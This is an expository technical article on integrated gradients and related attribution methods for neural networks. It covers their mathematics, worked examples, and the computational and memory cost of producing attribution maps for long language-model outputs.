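# Gradient-based attribution on large models: the cost of computing attribution maps and the work of reading them

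## What an attribution map is and what it takes to make and use one

Gradient-based attribution is a family of techniques for explaining why a neural network produced a particular output from an input. Each technique scores every part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts are pixels in a network that labels photographs, and tokens in a language model. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which software splits a text before the model processes it. The full set of scores is an attribution map, which people usually view as a heatmap with stronger colour over the parts that scored higher.

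The best-known technique is integrated gradients (IG). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it and tried it on two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry network. IG is limited in practice on large language models because one map can require running the model hundreds of times, and a person still has to interpret the map.

### Gradients, passes and embeddings

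A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and running them from input to output is called a forward pass. The gradient is a set of slopes, one for each input value. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that value changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. If brightening one pixel by 0.001 raises the network's score for "fireboat" by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 2.

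A backward pass finds the slopes for all the pixels together, while measuring them by nudging would take an extra forward pass for each pixel. The backward pass starts at the output and goes through the operations in reverse order, using the chain rule of calculus to combine each operation's slope with the slopes of the operations after it. One forward pass and one backward pass therefore give the slope for every input value, whether there are a hundred or a million.

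Text needs an extra step because the word "onion" can't be changed by 0.001. A language model first converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (thousands of them in a large model). Each of these numbers has its own slope, and an attribution method has to combine a token's slopes into one score, for instance by multiplying each slope by the matching number and adding up the products.

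### From the plain gradient to integrated gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient as the map. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much it matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. They took the absolute value of the gradient for each colour channel and kept the largest of the three at each pixel, which requires only one backward pass. Pixel-level maps of this kind tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A bigger problem is that the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a pixel, while people usually want to know how much the pixel's current value contributed to the score.

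*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input, the gradient multiplied by the input value, as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that value were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero, which is often untrue in neural networks. One very common operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. When its input is negative, its slope is zero, so no gradient passes back through it. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences containing both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. In the sequence they plotted, gradient times input missed GATA.

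Sundararajan and colleagues give a much smaller example, the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. The baseline is the reference input that stands for absent information. F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Moving from the baseline to the input therefore raises F by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, so it attributes none of that increase to x, the function's only variable.

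IG averages the slope along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, i is the index of one input value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so IG returns ½ × 2 = 1.

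That value of 1 equals F(2) − F(0) because IG scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation of an attribution library, has a two-variable example. The function is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), with inputs 3 and 1 and a baseline of zeros, so the output goes from 0 to 1. IG gives 1.5 to x₁, which raised the output, and −0.5 to x₂, which lowered it. Gradient times input uses only the slope at the input, so it can overstate a contribution as well as miss one. Here it would give 3 and −1, a total of 2, which is double the real change.

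Software cannot compute the integral exactly for a real network, so it averages the gradients at points along the line, called steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) points out that IG with a single step and a zero baseline reduces to gradient times input.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. IG gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every possible order, gives each input ½. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

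The baseline is also a choice. They use a black image for photographs and an all-zero embedding for text. No real token has an all-zero embedding, but they justify the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the pixel belongs to the pictured object, such as a panda's black fur. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

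### One map from start to finish

A tutorial from TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, applies integrated gradients (IG) to a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. The user first picks an output, here the probability of the label "fireboat" (about 40%), and then a baseline, here a black image. The software makes copies of the photograph that range from black to normal brightness, runs a forward and a backward pass on each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the photograph's difference from black. The probability has largely levelled off by 60% of normal brightness, so the gradient at the original photograph alone would not capture most of the earlier change.

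To draw the heatmap, the software adds up the absolute values of each pixel's scores over the three colour channels. This removes the signs, so a viewer can't tell which pixels raised the probability and which lowered it. The bright areas fall more on the water cannons and jets of water than on the boat. The network may therefore recognise fireboats by their spray and do badly on one with its pumps off. The tutorial doesn't settle this, which would require running the network again on photographs of idle fireboats or on images with the jets painted out.

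| Stage | Whose time | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose an output | Person | Once per question |
| Choose a baseline | Person | Usually once per model |
| Compute the scores | Machine | Every map |
| Draw the heatmap | Machine (very little) | Every map |
| Look at it | Person | Every map |
| Form a hypothesis | Person | Whenever something stands out |
| Check the hypothesis | Person and machine | Every hypothesis |

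A faster algorithm shortens only the step in the third row. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that, for a film review and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, IG takes 6.45 seconds and gradient times input takes 0.63 seconds. Studying the map for half a minute takes longer than either computation.

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with a language model. A developer has written a prompt that asks a model to judge restaurant dishes against a diner's tastes, with three worked examples. For a diner who cannot eat eggs, the model describes quiche Lorraine as a tart with cheese and eggs and then calls it worth trying. The developer selects that recommendation, and the tool computes gradient-based scores for all the text before it.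 One sentence in the second worked example has a high score, shown by dark shading. It correctly warns that onion soup contains onions, which that diner dislikes, but the next line recommends the soup, probably because of a copy-and-paste error. The developer corrects the line and runs the prompt again to check the fix.

The heatmap highlighted a sentence near the mistake, and the developer found the mistake itself by ordinary reading. Tenney and colleagues offer the case as an illustration of their tool, so it doesn't show how often this works. They also caution that most methods of this kind do not causally predict what a model will do, so the developer needs the re-run to test the hypothesis.

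### Three jobs for a reader

People want different things from an attribution map, and the kind of help that would save them time varies too. Some want to know whether to trust the method at all, some want to understand one output, and others want to find patterns in a model's behavior that appear only across many inputs.

Trust in the method depends on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They hold that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring that a tool's explanations are faithful because users do better with it. If a system highlighted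 random content words when the model was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

The distinction matters most where the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the real basis of the prediction. Because any explanation simplifies, they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, not for perfect faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right about human judgement, more readers or more patient ones would not help in judging faithfulness,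 and the natural substitute is automatic checks, such as deleting the top-scored tokens and watching the output.

Understanding a single output is different, because the reader has to supply part of the explanation. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* that a heatmap is only a mask over an input. The reader still has to put into words why the model made its prediction, which can be hard to get right. Cui and Fan list three possible reasons why a map looks odd: the attribution method is at fault, the model is poor, or the model has picked up a real pattern that people do not know about.

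Sundararajan and colleagues could check one of their maps against the network itself. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. That looked wrong, so they examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They had weaker evidence for their reading of a retinal scan, where the edges of lesions scored positive and the interiors negative. They inferred that the network relies on the boundary of a lesion, which may well be correct, but they based this on how the map looked.

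Looking for patterns takes many maps, since IG explains one input at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Over a set of questions, "how many" and "total number" pointed to a numeric answer, as expected, but the name "charles" pointed to a yes/no answer, which makes no sense. A reader might suspect this from one map, but would have to test more questions about people named Charles to see whether the network does it regularly. The computation and reading both grow with the number of inputs, so a thousand questions need a thousand maps, and a person or program has to go through them. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) addresses this with a method that builds on IG to produce attributions for a whole dataset.

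### When the output is thousands of tokens long

The network that Simonyan and colleagues studied chose among 1,000 labels, so explaining its output meant explaining one number. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Explaining a response therefore starts with choosing a target span, the tokens to be explained. Explaining them one by one requires a separate attribution run for each token. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the time for IG on a 5,000-token response at more than 10 hours.

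Another option is to turn the whole span into a single number. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, hold the response y fixed and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens given the prompt x:

F(x; y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

The baseline replaces the prompt tokens under study with the end-of-text token. The method then uses the slope of the straight line between the baseline run and the original run (a secant) in place of the gradient at a point. In the ReLU example, that slope is (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the same answer as IG, without IG's intermediate steps. A positive score means that a token supports the response, and a negative score means that it opposes the response. DeepLIFT, the earlier method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also works with differences from a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that it can give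 different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function.

Reducing the span to a single number does not settle which tokens get the credit. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that a prompt token can affect the answer directly or through the tokens the model generates in between. Pan and colleagues measured this effect on Qwen-3 8B, an open model, with a method that propagates relevance scores backward through the network. As the reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the model answered directly, 26% of the prompt tokens known to matter ranked in the top tenth, compared with less than 10% when it reasoned first. Jacovi and Goldberg object to tests that use people's idea of the right evidence, but the objection has less force here because the task was to retrieve facts placed in a long text and the model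 had answered correctly.

Long outputs also make more work for the reader. If every token of a 5,000-token response had its own map, the reader would have 5,000 heatmaps to look at. Tenney and colleagues let the user merge tokens into words, sentences or paragraphs and add up the scores within each, which makes a long prompt much easier to scan. They acknowledge that a long segment can look more important than its score implies, both because it covers more of the screen and because it sums over more tokens.

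## Counting the passes: why integrated gradients is expensive

The computation that IG requires is a product of four numbers:

pairs of passes = steps × baselines × separately explained outputs × inputs

Integrated gradients runs one forward pass and one backward pass at each step. For one photograph, one label, a black baseline and 50 steps, that makes 50 pairs of passes. With five baselines, the ten most likely labels and 1,000 photographs, the count rises to 50 × 5 × 10 × 1,000, or 2.5 million pairs.

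Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, write the compute needed for one map as N(C_fwd + C_bwd), where N is the number of steps and C_fwd and C_bwd are the compute for a forward and a backward pass. The number of pixels or tokens is not in the formula because one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. IG therefore needs less compute than methods that switch inputs on and off. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, compare ways of explaining why a bank's loss forecast changed and count 2ᵏ − 2 extra model runs for exact Shapley values with k inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. IG needs one forward and one backward pass per step, however many inputs there are. Each pass takes longer on a longer text, so the Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* lists document length among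 the method's limitations.

The baseline factor grows when users average over many baselines to avoid depending on one. Sampling reduces the number of passes. Each draw picks a random baseline and a random point on its path and computes a single gradient there, so 1,000 draws take 1,000 forward-backward pairs, however many baselines they cover. Reproducible results can still require many draws. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built classifiers from language models that answer four-option medical questions and estimate their own uncertainty, then attributed that uncertainty to the tokens of the question. With Llama-2-7B, the token rankings from 1,024 draws failed their reproducibility checks, so they averaged three sets of 1,024. This took 3,072 pairs per question, or about 307,000 for the 100 questions they studied.

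Testing an attribution method multiplies the number of inputs that need maps. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, consider a test of how much maps shift when an image changes slightly. With 100 images, 50 altered copies of each and 200 steps per map, such a test takes about a million pairs of forward and backward passes.

### What the backward pass keeps in memory

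Backward passes use memory as well as time. If a network computes c = a × b, the slope of c with respect to a is b, so the software needs the value that b had during the forward pass. For a ReLU, it needs a record of whether the input was positive. It therefore stores these intermediate values, called activations, until the backward pass has used them. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines an activation as anything that the forward pass creates and the gradient computation needs, which excludes the model's parameters. Software that only generates text can discard most of these values as it goes. A graphics card with enough memory to run a model can therefore run out when computing a single gradient.

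Suppose a model has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 two-byte numbers. For a text of 6,000 tokens, one set of these numbers takes 49 megabytes of memory per layer, or about 1.6 gigabytes across all the layers, and each layer has to keep several sets. Running 50 IG steps at once raises the memory needed for just one set per layer to 79 gigabytes.

No IG step depends on another, so software can stack the interpolated copies of the input into a batch and send them through the model together, which makes fuller use of a parallel chip. Captum puts all the steps into one batch by default, but it has a setting that splits them into smaller chunks and runs them one after another. Smaller chunks need less memory and usually take longer, but the number of passes is the same.

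Another option, activation checkpointing, is to store only some activations and recompute the others. The software recovers each missing value by rerunning the forward pass from the nearest stored one (*Know What You Need*, 2026). *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) gives an example in which 36 operations each need a stored input. The software can divide them into six groups of six, keep the input to each group, and rebuild one group at a time, so it holds 6 + 6 = 12 values at once instead of 36. More generally, the best equal division of n layers needs memory proportional to √n (*Dive into Big Model Training*, 2022). Checkpointing doesn't change the gradients, but it requires up to one extra forward pass.

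*Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes a family of models for robotics and other physical tasks, puts the overhead of recomputing activations at about 33% more operations per training step. The percentage should be higher for attribution. In training, the backward pass computes gradients for both the parameters and the activations, so it takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and an extra forward pass turns three units of work into four. Attribution needs only the gradients that lead back to the input, so its forward and backward passes take about the same number of operations, and the extra pass turns two units into three, an increase of 50%. The Cosmos 3 developers reduced their overhead by keeping the activations that save the most recomputation per byte, and the same selection would work for attribution.

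### Errors from too few steps

A small example shows what happens when there are too few steps. Let F = x₁x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), so the points on the straight path are (2α, 3α). The slope of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α on the path and averages 1.5 from α = 0 to α = 1. IG therefore gives x₁ a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Similarly, x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3, and the two scores add up to the true change in F, which is 6.

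Sundararajan and colleagues' formula for software divides the path into m equal intervals and takes the slope at the far end of each, a right-hand sum. In this example the slope rises along the path, so the sum is always too high, at 6 + 6/m.

| Rule | Steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total | Error in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-hand sum | 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.50 | 1.50 |
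| Right-hand sum | 50 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 6.12 | 0.12 |
| Midpoint | Any number | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The midpoint rule takes the slope in the middle of each interval. It is exact here because the slopes change linearly with α, so the overestimate in one half of an interval cancels the underestimate in the other half. Slopes in a real network do not change linearly, so every rule has some error.

Users of a real network do not know the correct scores, but they know from completeness that the scores should sum to F(x) − F(x′). The completeness gap is the difference between this total and the sum of the computed scores. Checking it takes almost no extra computation, since it only requires the network's output at the two ends of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the gap and add steps if it is too large. Their usual 20 to 300 steps brought the sum within 5% of the correct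 total. In the example above, where the correct total is 6, the right-hand sum reaches a 5% gap, or 0.3, at 20 steps. Captum can return the gap along with the map.

A large gap proves that some scores are wrong, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that they are right, because a map may contain thousands of scores whose errors can cancel. Take G = x₁² + 2x₂ − x₂², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The correct scores are 1 and 1. A right-hand sum with four steps gives 1.25 and 0.75. Both scores are off by 0.25, but they add up to the true change of 2, so the gap is zero. With one step the scores are 2 and 0, and the gap is still zero. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, point out that in general the gap is only a lower bound on the true error.

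Achara and colleagues found the opposite: the ranking of the tokens was stable, but the sum was badly off. They wrote four test questions and measured the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. With an all-zero baseline, taking more samples hardly changed the order of the tokens (the median rank correlation was 0.984), yet the median gap in the sum was 0.64. Stopping early might therefore be enough for finding the highest-ranked tokens, but not for using the sizes of the scores.

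Their study also has a case where the gap was tiny but the map explained the wrong thing. Adding a test result to one medical question lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To run IG between the versions with and without the result, they had to make both texts the same length and line up the matching words. This alignment changed how the model responded to the shorter version. Uncertainty now rose by 0.003 along the path, and the IG scores added up to almost exactly that increase. The completeness gap could not reveal the problem, which they found by running the model on the reference text before and after the alignment.

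A stricter test is to compare the whole map with one computed using many more steps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measures the average difference between each map and a 300-step version for AlexNet, an early image network, and concludes that 128 steps are enough. This check takes a lot of compute for a single input, but it makes sense for someone who will produce thousands of maps from the same model and can run it once on a sample.

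### Step counts in practice

The Alan Turing Institute gives the same 20 to 300 steps for text. Captum's default is 50 steps. Myana and colleagues used 200 in their comparisons of image methods, and Martino and Tschiatschek used 300. For a translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear, and they made a separate map for every output token. A 20-token translation at 1,000 steps would take 20,000 pairs of forward and backward passes.

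Some uses need far fewer steps. *SwiftLoop* (2026), a method for saving computation in models that run the same layers repeatedly, uses IG scores to train a small predictor of where more computation is worthwhile. It computes these scores with only two to four midpoints. Rankings from fewer than four points had correlations of 0.71 to 0.99 with those from four. Four points is itself a coarse setting, so this agreement doesn't show that the rankings are close to those from the exact integral, but it may be good enough for training a predictor.

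At the other extreme, Achara and colleagues computed one map by averaging over 128 reference prompts. They used 512 points for 123 of the references and 2,048 points for the five that needed more:

123 × 512 + 5 × 2,048 = 73,216 gradient evaluations

Giving every reference 2,048 points would have taken 262,144 passes. Adding points only where the gap was large cut the planned count by 72%, not counting the earlier runs that showed which references needed refining. The average gap over the references was 0.004 and the largest was 0.025. These figures are for one question.

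Running time grows with the step count, as the formula implies. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) tests IG in a detector for text altered to fool a classifier. On RoBERTa, the time rose linearly from 0.043 seconds per text with 10 steps to 0.296 seconds at the highest step count. These times are short because RoBERTa is a fairly small language model and each text has one output to explain.

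### A 5,000-token response

The outputs factor dominates when a language model writes at length. Consider a model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a response of 5,000 tokens, and IG with 50 steps and one baseline. The estimate needs a few assumptions:

- A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token (one multiplication and one addition), and a backward pass to the input takes about 2 more.
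- The hardware sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.
- The estimate ignores the part of attention whose cost grows with the square of the text's length. Attention is the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones.

One token then requires 4 × 8 × 10⁹ = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per step. Fifty steps require 1.6 × 10¹² operations, which take 0.008 seconds.

Suppose the user wants a separate map for each token of the response. The map for the first response token requires running the model on only the 1,000 prompt tokens, while the map for the last requires running it on almost 6,000 tokens. The average is about 3,500, so the total is 5,000 × 3,500 × 0.008 = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours. Pan and colleagues report more than 10 hours for a response of this length, which is the same order of magnitude.

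Suppose the user asks for one map of the response's summed log-probability. A single forward pass over the 6,000 tokens gives all 5,000 log-probabilities, and a single backward pass can start from their sum. This takes 6,000 × 0.008 = 48 seconds, about 2,900 times less.

The map of the sum is not an approximation to the 5,000 separate maps. It is exactly their sum. Write fₜ for the log-probability of response token t, so that F = Σₜ fₜ. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and the same holds for integrals, so

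IGᵢ(F) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂(Σₜ fₜ)/∂xᵢ dα = Σₜ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂fₜ/∂xᵢ dα = Σₜ IGᵢ(fₜ)

with every slope taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The argument works equally well for a finite number of steps, provided all the maps use the same points. Achara and colleagues rely on it too, since their uncertainty measure is a sum of several probabilities. In one of their checks, attributing the total directly and adding up the separate attributions gave almost identical results.

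The proof requires the response to stay fixed while only the prompt moves from the baseline to its real value. If the user also wants to score earlier response tokens, computing the map for token 3,000 involves moving the 2,999 response tokens before it along a path as well, while the map for token 10 involves moving only nine. The maps then no longer share a path, so their sum need not match the version that takes less compute.

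The user loses the breakdown by response token. The separate maps form a table of 5,000 × 1,000 scores, which shows how much each prompt token contributed to each response token. The single map keeps only the 1,000 column totals, one for each prompt token. A prompt token that adds 3 to the log-probability of one sentence and subtracts 3 from that of another gets a total of zero, the same as a token that had no effect.

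Computing one map per sentence for 100 sentences of 50 tokens each would take about 47 minutes under the same assumptions. A user who needs all 5,000 maps can share one forward pass per step among them. This leaves mainly the backward passes and cuts the 39 hours roughly in half, but the activations must stay in memory throughout. Few-pass methods such as FlashTrace and DeltaTrace also remove the factor of 50.

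### Placing the steps better

A user can also get more accuracy out of each step. Captum uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature by default, which chooses both the positions of the points and their weights. With n points it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1, so one point is enough for the x₁x₂ example. This guarantee does not apply to ReLU networks, because their slopes jump. For piecewise linear networks, a user can find every jump and compute the integral exactly, but Swain and Singhi put the number of gradient computations at about 14,000 per image for a large model.

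Other methods put more points where the output is changing. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, plotted the probability of the correct label as an image brightened from black. The probability was already 0.83 a quarter of the way along, compared with 0.89 at full brightness. With evenly spaced points, three quarters of the steps would cover only the last 0.06 of the increase.

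Their method first divides the path into a few equal intervals and runs a forward pass at each boundary. It then allocates steps in proportion to the square root of the change in probability across each interval. Suppose there are four intervals and 40 steps, and the probability rises by 0.83 in the first interval and 0.02 in each of the others. The first interval gets about 27 steps and the others about 4 each. Without the square root, the first interval would get about 37 steps and the others about one each, which they found was too few.

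On InceptionV3, an image network, this method reached the same completeness gap 2.6 times faster than even spacing at a tolerance of 0.02, and 3.6 times faster at 0.005. The extra forward passes took at most 3.2% of the total time. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse, because some intervals again got almost no steps.

Swain and Singhi choose the points once per model instead of once per image. They measured how fast the gradients change along the path for 200 images, picked the positions that minimise an upper bound on the error, and used these positions for about 40,000 other images. With 16 steps on InceptionV3, the average gap fell from 71% of the true total to 40%. With 64 steps it fell from 17% to 12%, and with 128 only from 6.6% to 6.5%, so better placement helps most when there are few steps. Evenly spaced points still missed the 5% target at 128 steps, but Swain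 and Singhi used a left-hand sum, which converges slowly. A better rule might have reached the target.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) introduces a variant of IG that gives more weight to the part of the path where the model makes its decision, and it concentrates the steps there. Concentrating the steps improved the variant but had only a minor effect on ordinary IG. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other two papers, which mainly measured the completeness gap, because a smaller gap doesn't have to produce a visibly different map.

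Better placement reduces the computation, but by much less than the number of outputs multiplies it. A speed-up of 3.6 times would still leave almost 11 hours of the 39 in the earlier example. None of these studies tested the placement methods on long generated text.

### Path variants that cost more per step

Some methods change the path, usually to get cleaner maps rather than to save time. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it, whereas ordinary IG gradually brightens a black image. Each step of Blur IG needs a new blurred copy, which takes a lot of computation to produce.

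*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes Guided IG, a method designed to avoid regions where the gradients are large and noisy. At each step, the software computes the gradient and, among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, moves only those with the smallest slopes (the lowest 10%, for example) towards the input. Each new point on the path depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the software has to compute the points one by one rather than in batches.

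Myana and colleagues' own method, entropy-regularised IG (ERIG), keeps the straight path but divides the credit differently. At each step it measures how much the output has changed since the previous point. It then squares the gradient at every pixel, converts the squares into positive weights that add up to 1, and divides the change in output among the pixels according to those weights. A temperature setting controls how evenly it spreads the credit.

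They timed these methods on ResNet-101, an image network, using an A100 graphics chip and a batch size of 64. The table lists their timings beside the completeness gaps that Swain and Singhi measured on InceptionV3 with evenly spaced steps.

| Method | Milliseconds per step | Seconds for 200 steps | Gap at 16 steps | Gap at 128 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 1.6 | 0.3 | 71% | 7% |
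| ERIG | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 by construction | 0 by construction |
| Blur IG | 9.4 | 1.9 | 89% | 11% |
| Guided IG | 31.7 | 6.3 | 79% | 61% |

Guided IG is about 20 times slower per step than IG, even though both need one forward and one backward pass. Extra steps also help it less than they help the other methods. Swain and Singhi suggest that this is because its path in practice depends on how many points the software uses, so adding steps changes the integral as well as the accuracy. Reaching a 5% gap with Guided IG would therefore take a long time.

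ERIG's weights add up to 1 at each step, so its scores always add up to the total change in output, however few steps there are. Because the gap between the two is always zero, users can't use it to decide how many steps are enough. Myana and colleagues found that ERIG maps changed far less than IG maps when the image changed slightly, and that ERIG did about as well as the best alternative in tests that removed or restored the top-scored pixels. They caution that stability does not guarantee faithfulness. For example, a high enough temperature gives every pixel the same score, so the map is perfectly stable but doesn't show which pixels matter.

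Martino and Tschiatschek's FRInGe is slower still. It changes the image step by step so that the model's prediction moves towards equal probability for every label, and each step requires solving a system of equations, which takes many extra passes. On six image networks, it took 44 to 319 seconds per image, 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps.

### From operations to seconds

Counting passes or operations gives the total work, not the waiting time. Mei and Lin note that running evaluations in parallel shortens the wait but leaves the total work unchanged. On 50 chips, the 48-second map could take about a second.

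Published timings show that the number of steps only loosely determines running time. Martino and Tschiatschek measured 11.59 seconds for 300 steps of IG on ResNet-101, or 39 milliseconds per step, on an H100. Myana and colleagues measured 1.6 milliseconds per step for the same method and network on the older A100, so each step took about 24 times as long on the newer chip. The most likely explanation is batching, since 39 milliseconds is close to what Guided IG took when it had to process its points one at a time. Differences in software or numerical precision may also have contributed.

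The running time of IG also depends on the network's architecture. In Martino and Tschiatschek's timings, IG took 1.95 seconds on VGG-19 and 2.90 seconds on ResNet-18, although VGG-19 does roughly ten times as much arithmetic per image. VGG-19 has a few very large layers, which the chip can probably process more efficiently.

The 39-hour and 48-second figures both assume a sustained hardware speed, and both would double if the actual speed were half that. The attention term that the estimate left out would add roughly 15% for a 6,000-token text in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. For a text ten times as long, it would exceed the rest of the computation combined. Memory limits could also force the software to recompute activations, which would raise the 48 seconds to 72. None of this changes the ratio between the two figures much, so the ratio is more reliable than either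 figure.

The extra passes also may not improve the map. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares IG on language models with a method that needs only one gradient, and finds that IG takes about 20 times as much computation and gives worse results. In its example, IG assigned too much influence to the earliest tokens and hid the word that settled the answer, "Columbia". The suggested cause is that points near an all-zero baseline are unlike any text the model has processed, and gradients there are large enough to dominate the average. Adding steps would only make the estimate of that average more precise. The comparison used one baseline and a straight path. A different baseline might do better, but finding one means computing more maps.

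## Timed comparisons with methods that need only a few passes

Several newer methods can map a whole response with one to three passes through the model, whereas IG needs a forward and a backward pass at every step. Their developers have timed them on language models and tested the quality of the maps. Most of these tests delete the highest-scored tokens first and measure how fast the model's probability for its output falls. One metric, RISE, is the average probability remaining during deletion, so lower is better. A variant called MAS adds a penalty when the sizes of the attribution scores don't match the sizes of the drops in probability.

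### FlashTrace

FlashTrace, a gradient-free method by Pan and colleagues, runs the model forward once, stores the activations, and estimates how much of each token's internal vector came from each of the other tokens.

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds vectors from earlier tokens to the vector of token i. The contribution of source token j is αᵢⱼvⱼ. Here vⱼ is a vector that the layer computes from token j alone, and αᵢⱼ is a single number, the attention weight. FlashTrace scores a contribution z to a vector y by how much y would shrink without it:

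score = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. If y = (3, 1) and z = (2, 0), removing z shrinks the sum from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. If z = (−1, 0), removing it raises the sum to 5, and the score is 0. FlashTrace therefore has no negative scores and can't show that a token counted against the response.

Information Flow Routes (IFR), the earlier method on which FlashTrace builds, makes this comparison separately for every target token. With M target tokens and N tokens in the whole text, it compares M × N pairs of vectors in each layer. FlashTrace avoids this because vⱼ is the same whichever token receives it, so it can come out of the sum over the target tokens:

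Σᵢ αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

If three target tokens attend to a source token with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the software multiplies vⱼ once by the total weight, 0.8, and compares the result with the sum of the three target vectors.

Pan and colleagues describe this as a reduction from O(M·N) to O(N), meaning that the work grows with the length of the text (N) but no longer with the length of the target span (M). This is a slight simplification, because the software still has to add up M × N attention weights. If each vector has D numbers, the work per layer falls from about M × N × D operations to N × (M + D). For 5,000 target tokens, 6,000 tokens in all and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it falls from 123 billion operations to 55 million. More than half of the 55 million are additions of attention weights, which are very simple operations.

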